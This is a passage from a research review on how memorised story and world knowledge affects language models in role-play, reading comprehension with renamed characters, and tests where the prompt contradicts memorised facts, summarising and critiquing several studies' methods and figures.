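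The same study shows that memorised facts can make answers worse. In one task, the model plays Harry Potter just after the Sorting Hat has placed him in a house, and is asked what he makes of a look from Professor Snape. With the basic prompt, the model talked about Snape's guilt, his true loyalty and his final actions, which Harry learns about years later. With RoleFact, it said the look suggested dislike and suspicion. The first answer is close to prior distraction, because the prompt sets the moment in the story and the model uses facts from later in it.

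Such errors were common. Sadeq and colleagues checked a sample of unsupported claims by hand and found that, with the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 made 26.5 claims about the future per 100 replies to questions about a scene. RoleFact reduced this to 14.7. When the task was to continue a dialogue from the script, the number fell from 57.2 to 38.5. They did not repeat this comparison with anonymised characters, so it is unclear how many of the errors depended on the name. But a single average can mislead, because removing a name could deprive the model of useful facts on one question and stop it from revealing the ending on another.

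### Characters that no model remembers

A model that departs from its profile may be falling back on its usual behaviour as an assistant, which tends to be polite and cautious, rather than following the original story. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in *ANIMASK*, using stories that the models had not memorised. These were 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished scripts for Chinese short dramas.

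They tested each of their six models for memory of every story in five ways:

- The model read the first 300 words and tried to identify the work.
- It filled in a character's name removed from a 50-word passage.
- It tried to continue the text word for word after a 60-word extract.
- It predicted the ending from the title and a summary of the opening situation.
- It answered whether it knew the story from the title, author and place of publication.

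The researchers reviewed by hand every result that suggested a model had memorised a work. They attributed these results to other causes, such as easily guessed names and scene headings that scripts repeat. They replaced one story because any model could guess its missing names. These checks are more thorough than asking a model once to name the work, since it may have memorised the text or ending of a work it fails to name.

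In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped each story a little over halfway through and had a model continue it by playing the main characters. Each character had a detailed profile based on the story so far. Whenever a character faced an important choice, the researchers also ran that moment without the profile. The model still had the character's name, location, factual memories and the events so far, but the only description was a sentence telling the model it was a character in the story.

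Another model then placed each action on a five-step scale, from yielding to using force, threats, theft or deception. Without seeing the character's action, it also decided which steps the profile supported. The table covers 2,824 choices by characters who had shown in interviews that they still knew who they were. A choice counts as a conflict if the action taken without the profile was on a step the profile didn't support.

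| Model | Profile not needed for a suitable action (%) | Profile changed the action to a suitable one (%) | Conflicts won by the profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73 | 16 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74 | 18 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 16 | 54 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74 | 16 | 60 |

With the profile, the models chose suitable actions 80% to 86% of the time. They would have acted suitably without it in about three choices out of four, so most of their suitable choices are weak evidence that they used the profile. A profile that places Harry in Gryffindor creates the same problem, because a model could give that answer from memory. When the profile conflicted with their usual behaviour, all the models except Gemini followed the profile more often than not.

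The figures for how often the profile changed an action are probably too low. The characters had been acting on their profiles up to each choice, so the events in the prompt still partly reflected the profile even after the researchers removed it. The researchers also ran each story only once with each model, and one AI judge made all the assessments.

Caution explains many of the failures. When a profile called for a character to cross a line, GPT-5.5 did so 64% of the time and the other models 79% to 87% of the time. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview, yet backed away from a forceful action that her profile called for. The model also backed away when it wasn't given her profile. Across all the characters, how well a character described its own traits in interviews was almost unrelated to how often its profile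 changed what it did.

This matters for tests in which a profile changes a famous character's personality. Suppose the prompt makes Harry Potter ruthless and the model still plays him as kind. The model may be using what it memorised about Harry from the novels, or it may avoid playing any character as ruthless. If the model plays him just as kindly when the same profile calls him "Alex Ryden", and it does not recognise him as Harry, then it is more likely that the model avoids ruthlessness in general.

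### Why the results differ

The largest fall came from the study that checked individual claims, on questions where knowing the story helped a lot. CharacterEval also scores knowledge, but with an overall mark from 1 to 5, which may not register one missing or mistaken detail. Most of its other marks are for qualities such as fluency and empathy, which a model can show without remembering the plot. The sizes of the falls are not directly comparable, because one is a fall of 0.092 in an average mark and the other is a fall of 16 percentage points in supported claims.

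A full profile also leaves fewer gaps for the model to fill from memory. In the study of famous and invented characters, profiles were about 700 words long and familiarity made little difference. The typical profile in ACTOR had only 120 words, although the prompt also described the scene and earlier actions. The profile of the baronet's heir gives his studies and family position but describes his temperament and goals as not yet shown. A model that recognises him from *Persuasion* can fill that gap. The sitcom characters in *Why Bother Me Again?* are a more extreme case. Their anonymised profiles were almost useless for predicting their preferences, but knowledge of the original characters did help.

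The size of a gap also depends on how well the researchers hid the characters. Peng and Chen replaced one name per prompt, and Gao and colleagues replaced all the names but kept the plot. The characters in ANIMASK were not already famous, so they didn't need hiding.

The studies differ in all these ways at once, so their results cannot show which difference matters most. One experiment could separate their effects by giving the same characters short and long profiles, hiding only the main name in one version and every identifying detail in another, and scoring the same replies for both facts and style.

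## How much names matter in understanding stories

When researchers hide the characters' names in a test of story comprehension, a model's score can fall by more than half or barely change. It falls most when the model has to work out who somebody is, and least when the supplied text contains the answer. The facts in these tests match the original stories, so a drop in score mostly reflects the loss of help from memory.

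### What the questions ask

Some questions only require the model to find something in the text. In a scene from the crime series *CSI*, an investigator asks a suspect whether he has ever been to the theatre and mentions a play called *Six Degrees of Separation*. Anyone who reads the scene can name the play, whatever the characters are called.

Naming a speaker is harder, because the answer may not be in the scene. One test replaces the speakers' names in dialogue from *The Big Bang Theory* with labels such as "P2". In one scene, P2 recalls suspecting a possum was in the closet and sending Leonard in with a pointy stick and a bag. The text shows that P2 isn't Leonard, but a model can conclude that P2 is Sheldon only if it knows the series or has a description of the characters.

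Answering questions about motive often takes both the text and some background knowledge. In the Chinese drama *Empresses in the Palace*, a consort congratulates a rival, Fucha, on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited Fucha, so the consort's kind words are a hint that the child may not be his. If the prompt doesn't mention the Emperor's absence, a model that has memorised the plot has an advantage.

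### Six tests and three models

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) compared all these kinds of task. They ran GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six existing tests, three times each, and averaged the results. They then replaced the main characters' names with Chinese ones and ran the tests again. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the name change.

| Task | Source | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | Average fall |
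|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the speaker of each line | Five television series | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 | 35.6 |
| Find mentions of the culprit | *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 | 15.4 |
| Summarise an episode | Television transcripts | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 | 13.1 |
| Link mentions of the same character | Nine films | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 | 10.0 |
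| Choose a personality trait | Classic novels | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 | 8.0 |
| Answer a question about a scene | *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 | 4.0 |

GPT-4o's score on naming speakers fell the most, from 78.2 to 32.0, a drop of 46.2 percentage points, or 59% of the original score. The paper's abstract gives the largest fall as 45.2% and its introduction as 45.8%, but neither matches the results.

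The top and bottom rows can be compared because *Friends* is also one of the five series in the speaker test. The models' memory of *Friends* is presumably equally good in both tests, yet they lost about nine times as many points when they had to name speakers. Each answer in the question-answering test is a phrase from the dialogue, so a model can find it without knowledge of the series.

All three models scored about 30 to 32 on naming speakers after the change. If those questions had four options, like those in a related check with human readers, guessing would score 25. GPT-4o's score may therefore have fallen furthest mainly because it started highest.

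Jiang and Ferraro suggest that tasks about actions depend more on memory than tasks about motives and personality. Llama's 16-point fall on personality doesn't fit that pattern well, but that figure may be imprecise. Every score on the personality test is an even whole number, which would be consistent with a sample of only 50 questions. In a sample of that size, a 4-point fall would be a difference of two answers.

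### How well the new names hid the source

Jiang and Ferraro also tested recognition directly. They collected 200 passages of about 312 words from 40 television series, films and novels, and asked the models which work each one came from. They replaced the characters' names in three ways, so that Sheldon and Amy, for example, became "P0" and "P1", Andrew and Sally, or Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

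| Names in the passage | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | DeepSeek V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Placeholders | 56 | 22 | 48 |
| Pseudonyms from the same culture | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| Pseudonyms from another culture | 40 | 24 | 32 |

Names from another culture hid the source best from GPT-4o and DeepSeek, while placeholders worked slightly better with Llama. Every model still recognised more than half the passages when the names were replaced with ordinary English pseudonyms. A study that replaces Sheldon with Andrew and finds that names have little effect may therefore have compared two versions that the model recognised almost equally well.

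Even with Chinese names, the models identified between a quarter and two-fifths of the passages. The researchers left minor characters' names unchanged, which probably helped, and the passages kept their original wording, as in the name cloze test. If the models recognised the material in the six main tests as often, the falls in the first table understate memory's contribution.

The researchers also used prompts to try to control the model's use of memory. In the speaker test with original names, they told the model in one prompt to recall the names directly from past dialogue, without reasoning. In another, they told it to work from relationships, events and personality traits, and not to retrieve who said each line. The table gives accuracy with each prompt, averaged where a prompt had two wordings.

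| Model | Plain prompt | Recall prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Jiang and Ferraro take the similarity between the first two columns as a sign that models recall the script by default. That is possible, but the reasoning prompt doesn't rule out memory, because the model has to match the traits it finds with "known characters", which it can only know from training. The fall of 7 to 8 points may come from doing without remembered lines while still using remembered personalities. It could also come from an instruction that makes the task more awkward.

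The recall prompt still gave better results on this task than the plain prompt after the names changed. This fits the recognition test, because asking for recall can help only if the model can still connect the scene with something it remembers.

The paper's summary describes performance as partly recovering when the reasoning prompt accompanies the new names, but 15 of the 18 combinations of model and test scored lower with the prompt than with new names alone. One stayed the same and two rose, by 1.4 and 2.0 points. The paper also argues that too much memory can impair reasoning, but no score rose when only the names changed. These tests therefore provide good evidence that memory helps models with canonical stories, but very little evidence that it misleads them.

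### Whether the questions were still answerable

A lower score can also mean that the renamed text is harder to understand. To check this, Jiang and Ferraro asked three graduate students to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, first with the original names and then with the new ones.

| Reader | Original names (%) | New names (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the series | 46.2 | 47.1 | +0.9 |
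| Had not seen the series | 60.7 | 58.0 | −2.7 |
| Knew the series | 86.6 | 84.4 | −2.2 |

The paper's main text gives the largest change as 2.2 points, although the second reader's was 2.7. Its appendix lists the third reader's change as 7.2, which looks like a misprint. None of the readers marked any question as unsolvable. In a separate check, they judged whether the new names had changed the correct answer or made it ambiguous, and found no such case in 300 judgements.

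This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because everyone answered the original version first. A reader who had worked out that a line belonged to Sheldon could remember the answer in the second round. Giving each version to different people would be a fairer check. The questions also came from television scripts, so the readers' answers provide little evidence about the films and novels.

More strikingly, the third reader scored 26 to 40 points higher than the other two. One reader is a small sample, but the result suggests that knowing the series helps people, as well as models, answer these questions.

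The published lists of replacement names have further problems. For *Friends*, Monica became Bojing and Joey became Cuixia. The appendix labels this list as gender-swapped, although the main text describes the replacements as keeping the characters' genders. When a model wrote descriptions of the renamed characters, it called Bojing "he" and Cuixia "she". A line that calls Monica "she" would then seem to be about somebody else.

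In the list of replacement names for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, "The Count" became "Nüxia", which can mean a heroine in Chinese martial-arts stories, and "Monte Cristo" became "Mingxia". A reader of the renamed text can't tell that these are the same man. A model asked about his personality would have to combine details about what look like two people, so some of the loss on novels probably comes from the replacements themselves.

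The *CSI* list contains only the investigators. The culprits are usually guest characters, so their names apparently weren't changed, yet the models became 14 to 17 points worse at finding the culprits. Perhaps the models no longer recognised the episode, or perhaps the mix of Chinese names for the police and English names for the suspects confused them. The summary test has a different weakness, because its score counts words shared with a summary written by a person. Each new name would lower the score unless the researchers also changed it in that summary.

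Changing the names in the speaker test removes information almost by design, because a question like "Which of these lines is Sheldon's?" becomes one about someone the model has never encountered. Jiang and Ferraro tried to compensate by adding short character descriptions written by GPT-4, such as "responsible, caring, and organized" for Monica, but these made no noticeable difference. A few adjectives contain much less information than a model has learned about Monica from ten seasons of a famous sitcom.

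### Naming people in video

The largest drops come from a test that uses sound and pictures. *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) used 200 clips from *The Big Bang Theory*, *Friends*, *House* and *How I Met Your Mother*. For every line, a model had to name the speaker, the people they were addressing, and anyone else taking part in the conversation. It also had to pick the earlier line that the speaker was replying to.

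Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with the original names. It received the soundtrack, a transcript, a cast list and a series of still frames with captions naming the faces. The researchers then replaced each name in the captions with a randomly lettered label, such as "Character C" for Sheldon Cooper. The scores below are out of 100. The last column shows the scores of a simple program that, for example, assigns each line to the face most often on screen while it is spoken.

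| Task | Original names | Random letters | Change | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 78.60 | 13.68 | −64.92 | 34.67 |
| People addressed | 68.11 | 15.73 | −52.37 | 19.49 |
| Others taking part | 57.68 | 46.06 | −11.62 | 36.98 |
| Earlier line replied to | 89.51 | 88.44 | −1.08 | 92.67 |

Losing access to memory can't easily explain a speaker score of 13.68. A viewer who had never heard of the series could still match a moving mouth to a caption. The simple program, which has no stored knowledge of television, was right more than twice as often as the model. The average clip has only about four speakers, so picking one at random would also do better.

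The labels probably broke the connection between the names spoken in the dialogue and the list of participants, which the task needs. Gemini's instructions were to look for names in the dialogue when deciding who was being addressed, and to choose its answers from the list. If Penny says "Leonard" on the soundtrack and the list contains only letters, the model has to work out which letter is Leonard before it can use the name.

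Gemini may also have recognised Sheldon and answered "Sheldon" when the correct answer was "Character C". That would be much closer to prior distraction, because the model would have used a remembered name in place of the supplied one. Or it may have mixed up the letters or invented new ones. Deußer and colleagues saw a model invent a label in a similar way when the word "Europe" was hidden behind a label in a question about Nobel laureates. The model answered with a made-up label instead of a country. Sorting Gemini's wrong answers into real names, wrong letters and invalid labels would show which error was most common. Chang and colleagues leave open how much of the fall is due to memorisation.

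The bottom row of the table is the best evidence that names matter only for some questions. Gemini received the same clips with the same labels, but its score hardly changed when the answer was a line number. However, memory could do little to help on this task, because people usually reply to whoever spoke last. The simple program beat Gemini by always choosing the previous line.

### What a polite remark really means

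The remark about Fucha's pregnancy comes from the test that Kang and colleagues built from 47 hours of expert commentary on *Empresses in the Palace*. The renaming experiment used 508 of the test's multiple-choice questions. Each question is about what a speaker really means, what a particular listener privately concludes, or whether a remark is sincere, falsely polite or openly rude. A random guess would be right between a quarter and a third of the time, depending on the question.

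The researchers replaced names, nicknames and titles containing names, but kept each character's rank, relationships and dialogue. They did this with two separate sets of pseudonyms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off.

| Model | Original names | First set | Second set | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.07 | 58.27 | −9.74 |
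| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.36 | 52.95 | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training on the task | 36.22 | 32.09 | 32.87 | −3.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 56.69 | 59.84 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on the task | 63.39 | 64.17 | 63.98 | +0.69 |

Qwen3.8-Max lost about 50 right answers with either set of pseudonyms, so which set was used made little difference. A loss of three to four points is fewer than 20 questions. Two of the models with losses that small started well above chance, but the untrained Qwen3-8B did not.

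All these losses are far smaller than those for naming speakers. Qwen3.8-Max's loss is more than twice the 4.0-point average for finding a phrase in a scene, while the other three models' losses are slightly below that average. In another experiment, the researchers added a short extract from the expert's commentary to the prompt, and accuracy for Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 65.7% to 85.2% on a separate set of questions. Much of what the models lacked was therefore an interpretation of the scene, and a model that recognises the characters may remember one from reviews and fan discussions.

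The trained model's score stayed stable, which suggests that most of the questions were still answerable with the new names. If the replacements had removed essential information, its score should have fallen too. Damage to the text from renaming is therefore a less likely explanation for the other models' lower scores here than it was for *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

But the trained model may still have used memory. It was trained on examples from the same drama, with the same cast. Kang and colleagues kept the training episodes out of a hidden test, but the renaming questions came from the public part of the collection, which may overlap with the training episodes. The model could have learned the palace's rivalries well enough to follow them without the names.

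Some of what the trained model learned was more general, since it also beat the untrained version on six Chinese and English tests of sarcasm and implied meaning. Renaming the characters in a drama that neither version had trained on would show whether this general skill is enough to remove the effect of names.

### Questions about whole films

*STAGE* found much smaller effects. Its researchers wrote 5,010 questions about 151 English and Chinese screenplays, which average about 30,000 words. Most questions require a model to combine several scenes, for example to explain why a character changed plans or when a relationship broke down. For each question, a search program chose eight extracts from the screenplay. The researchers also ran a closed-book test, with no extracts. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

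| Model | Extracts, original names | Extracts, pseudonyms | Closed book, original names | Closed book, pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2 | 61.8 | 19.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 61.4 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

When given the extracts, two models did slightly worse with pseudonyms and two did slightly better. In the closed-book test, all four did worse with pseudonyms, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The 95% confidence intervals for all eight differences include zero. With the extracts, the intervals extend to a loss of at most 2.75 points, so a fall as large as GPT-4o's on naming speakers would have been obvious. The closed-book intervals are wider, extending to a loss of about 6.6 points.

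Removing the screenplay extracts, by contrast, lowered the models' scores by 42 to 52 points. The models clearly relied on the extracts, and the original names were a poor substitute.

The closed-book scores with pseudonyms look surprisingly high for questions about unknown people in unnamed films, which may be because some of the questions reveal much of the plot. One asks how Clara Ford goes from trying to stabilise a family crisis to taking control of the house and finally breaking with Vivian Weston. A model that has memorised nothing about the film can turn that into a plausible answer. Much of the 19% that GPT-5.5 scored with original names may therefore come from the wording of the questions and not from memory.

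The search program found none of the necessary scenes for 626 questions. Memory should help most on these questions, and original names should make it easier to use. Yet all four models scored 1 to 4 points higher with pseudonyms (31% to 34%) than with original names (29% to 30%). The researchers ran the search separately on each version, so the two groups may not contain exactly the same questions. The difference is too small to suggest that original names did harm, but there is no sign that they helped on these questions.

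In another task, models kept a running account of a character's goals, knowledge and relationships as the film went on. With pseudonyms, they covered about 4 points more of the expected facts when each update started from a correct earlier account, and about 2 points less when it started from the model's own earlier account. Both figures are averages over the four models, and again the intervals include zero.

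*STAGE* used pseudonyms that fit the language and form of the original names, and left the plots unchanged. Results from the recognition test suggest that such pseudonyms often fail to hide a well-known work, so the models may have recognised some films in both versions. That could make the effect of memory look smaller than it is. But it can't explain why the models did so badly in the closed-book test with the original names.

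### Why the effects differ

A name can raise a score only if the model remembers something useful that the text doesn't already supply. Names can help a model identify who is speaking in a scene from *Friends*, because it knows the characters well and the scene has no speaker labels. They don't help with a question about what a character says, since the words are in the scene. Names also don't help much with the closed-book questions in *STAGE*, which the models answer without the text, because the models remember too few details of the films.

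The questions about *Empresses in the Palace* partly meet both conditions. The prompt contains the remark and its setting, but the speaker's motive may depend on earlier events that the model has memorised. This would also explain why one drama can produce a larger effect than 151 films, even with similarly recent models. Fans are more likely to discuss the meaning of a famous insult online than the exact order of events in a screenplay.

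The explanation fits less well for linking mentions of the same character, where models lost 8 to 13 points although the text should contain nearly everything they need. The replacement names may have caused this loss. Readers often use the gender a name suggests to decide whom "she" refers to, and at least one of the published lists changes that gender. If the film lists did the same, the new names would have made the task harder even for a model that remembered nothing. A control with invented characters would measure this effect.

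### When a name brings in later events

The role-play task in *STAGE* is one of the few tests here in which remembering more of the story can lower a score. The model plays a character at a fixed point in the film and must not use anything the character learns later. Another model scores each reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how faithful it is to the character and how well it keeps to what the character knows.

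Clara Ford is the pseudonym for Barbara in *August: Osage County*. At one point in the film, Barbara has just taken charge of her mother's house. Twenty scenes later, she learns what her mother has been keeping from her, rejects her and leaves. A model that plays Barbara at the earlier point but has memorised the ending may have her speak as if she had already rejected her mother.

The results point in that direction, but the effects are tiny. The table gives the range of changes across the four models when pseudonyms replaced the original names.

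| Quality | Single replies | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | −0.033 to −0.048 | −0.034 to −0.052 |
| Respect for the limits of the character's knowledge | +0.014 to +0.057 | +0.055 to +0.065 |

The rise in respect for those limits was statistically significant for every model in both formats, while the fall in fidelity was significant only for Qwen3-235B. The researchers made dozens of such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so some of these results could be due to chance. Still, fidelity fell in all eight comparisons and respect for the limits rose in all eight, which would be unlikely if names made no difference. These sixteen results are not independent, though, because the models and formats share the same films.

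In single replies with original names, the models already averaged between 4.89 and 4.98 for respecting the limits of what a character could know, so they had almost no room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 3.60 in longer conversations, but pseudonyms raised that by just 0.055. Most of its mistakes therefore either had a cause other than the names or came from a story it still recognised.

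## What happens when the prompt contradicts memory

Tests that leave well-known facts unchanged cannot show how often memory overrides the prompt, so researchers also write prompts that contradict what a model has memorised. In recent experiments, leading models almost always repeated a single false sentence when nothing else in the prompt competed with it. Models follow the prompt less often when its claim is absurd, when they have already given their own answer about a well-known subject, or when the wording of the question suggests the familiar answer.

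### How the tests work

The basic design has three steps, which Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) lay out in *That's Deprecated!*:

1. Ask the model a question with no supporting text and record its answer. This is the memorised answer, whether or not it is true.
2. Write a text that contradicts the answer, put it in front of the same question and ask again.
3. Sort the new answer into one of three groups: it matches memory, it matches the text, or it matches neither.

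If a model answers "Gryffindor" when asked for Harry Potter's Hogwarts house, the researcher adds a sentence to the prompt that puts him in Ravenclaw and repeats the question. The added sentence has to contradict the model's own answer, so models that answer differently may need different sentences.

Bae and colleagues tested how three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, respond when the prompt contradicts a memorised fact. The models mostly answered from memory when asked about capital cities, but mostly followed the prompt when asked who had won an Olympic gold medal, probably because medallists appear less often in training text than capitals. In both cases, the larger models relied more on memory. The results for each subject come from only 30 questions, each paired with 29 false answers.

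The researchers also had the models write short programs, then told them that a function they had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. All three usually kept using it, but the two larger models followed the prompt more often than the smallest, so a larger model does not always rely more on memory.

Many studies summarise the outcome with the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

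Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that give the original, memorised fact, and $p_s$ is the share that give the supplied one. In the invented four-version example, 16% of answers about the altered Harry gave the canon fact and 70% followed the profile, so the ratio is 16/86, or 19%. The ratio ignores the other 14% of answers. A useless model that gives a third answer in nearly every conflict would therefore have a ratio of zero if it followed the text in the rest.

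### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked who the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage.

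The main experiments used T5, an early language model from Google, which the researchers trained further to answer questions from passages. The model reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on Natural Questions, a general collection of questions, and up to 75% of the time when trained on questions about news articles.

Many of the remaining answers matched neither source. In one altered passage, the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" was changed from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". In a sample of 40 such answers, nearly half were invented and did not appear in the passage. A conflict can therefore cause an error even when the model does not give the memorised fact.

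Much of the memory in these experiments came from the extra training, not from pretraining. For the version trained on Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in that training, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. The high rates are therefore closer to test leakage than to a chatbot remembering Harry from the novels. Where the model had seen the answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% in a version with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

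Longpre and colleagues also found that models reverted to memorised answers more often if their training passages often lacked the answer, which would teach a model that the passage is unreliable. Adding altered passages to the training data, with the altered fact as the right answer, removed most of the problem, cutting the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%.

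Giving the model more passages does not entirely prevent it from reverting to memorised answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a memorisation ratio of 2 to 15% even after the researchers had altered every passage.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had ChatGPT write a passage supporting each false answer. One passage says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a royal palace, museums and an official government website as evidence. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own account of the facts it had memorised.

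One study tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on questions from PopQA, a collection of facts about subjects ranging from obscure to famous. It measured the memorisation ratio, which is how often a model kept its memorised answer rather than adopting the one in the prompt. When the prompt contained two false passages and none supporting the memorised answer, the ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The highest was 15.8%, for Google's PaLM 2. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the ratios ranged from 2.6% to 44.9% across the eight models, so models sometimes kept their memorised answers even when the false passages were fluent.

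The two studies used different models and different ways of answering. T5 wrote its own answers, while the newer models chose from the memorised answer, the supplied answer and "uncertain", and could give no other. The way the researchers wrote the false text also mattered. When Xie and colleagues gave the newer models passages with swapped names, these models often kept to the memorised answer as well, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

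One of the swapped passages includes the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The swap changed the city's name but left the monument, which still identified the original city. The larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models reverted to the original answer more often than the smaller ones, perhaps because they were better at detecting that such sentences made no sense.

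In a second experiment, the models saw one passage that matched their memory and one false passage. GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4% and ChatGPT's to 43.0%. Even with two false passages against one, GPT-4 chose the memorised answer about half the time. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio was about 80% for the most popular subjects.

A half-edited character profile creates a similar mixture. If one line puts Harry in Ravenclaw and another describes his evenings in the Gryffindor common room, the prompt contains evidence for both houses. A model that answers "Gryffindor" may be using the second line as well as its memory. To avoid this ambiguity, anyone who alters a fact in a profile should also change everything that depends on it.

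### When memory should win

A model can use memory when it should use the prompt, which is prior distraction, or use the prompt when it should use memory. Sun and colleagues tested for both errors in five tasks that used the same facts. In the first four, the model had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or give both answers and explain the conflict. In the fifth, it received two conflicting passages without being told which to prefer, and a good reply covered both.

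The researchers used three kinds of passage. The first agreed with the model's memorised answer, the second contradicted it plausibly and the third contradicted it absurdly. If a model had learned that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a plausible alternative would be the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one would be an alien dance party. They treated a fact as memorised only if the model gave the same answer to every wording of the question and rejected the alternative.

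All six models did worse with contradictory passages in every task except copying. GPT-5.2's results show how much the kind of contradiction matters. When the researchers told it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it chose the right one of four options this often:

| Passage in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 89.2 |
| Contradicts memory absurdly | 71.8 |
| Contradicts memory plausibly | 33.7 |

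The plausible passage lowered the model's score by 55.5 percentage points, even though the model had already shown that it had memorised the answer and had been told to use it. This is the reverse of prior distraction, because the model used the fact in the prompt when it should have used the one it had memorised.

Some of that fall may be reasonable. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, while a language model invented the absurd ones. A model given a good case for the other acceptable answer has some reason to switch to it. A false passage might cause a smaller fall when it contradicts a settled fact, such as a character's house in a published novel.

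GPT-5.2 makes both kinds of mistake, since its score fell 31 points when it had to follow absurd passages. Making it rely more on the prompt would reduce its errors on those passages but could make it worse at tasks that need memory. Stronger instructions changed the models' scores, but the same kind of passage remained the hardest.

Sun and colleagues also tried repeating a plausible passage several times. This helped models answer from the passage and did not greatly distract them when they had to answer from memory. But when models had to combine the passage with what they remembered, repetition made them favour the passage more. The share of errors in which they gave only the passage's answer rose from 32.0% to 45.7%, while the share in which they gave only the memorised answer fell from 26.1% to 15.3%.

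### One false sentence, alone and in conversation

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagree because they mixed three situations. If the prompt contains only a contradicting text, the quality of that text should matter most. If the model's own answer also competes with that text, the outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions name a source, the instructions should determine which source the model uses.

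He tested the second and third predictions on five models. He used 450 questions from PopQA, divided into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. For each question he wrote one false sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed it.) In one version, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In another, it first answered the question from memory, then received a statement that a new source disagreed, the false sentence, and the question again. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model adopted the false answer.

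| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the models were given only the sentence, the subject's fame made almost no difference, except for Llama. After the models had given their own answer, four of the five switched less often on famous subjects than on obscure ones, by 21 to 31 percentage points. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of switching by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The effect was least certain for Gemini, and it disappeared under some ways of counting replies that matched neither answer. The paper's discussion section gives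 94.6% as GPT-5.5's figure for famous facts, but its results section gives that figure for obscure ones.

Besides activating memory, the conversation puts the model's first answer into the prompt, so a model that repeats it could be copying supplied text. Copying alone would not explain why fame matters, since the first answer is in the prompt for obscure subjects too. But GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly from memory, and DeepSeek only 40%. If a model was guessing about an obscure film, switching was sensible, so part of the effect of fame may be that models guess less often about famous subjects. The main analysis did not control for whether the first answer was right.

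DeepSeek's low figures in the table might also suggest that it kept its own answer more often than it did. In the conversations, about a quarter of its replies matched neither answer.

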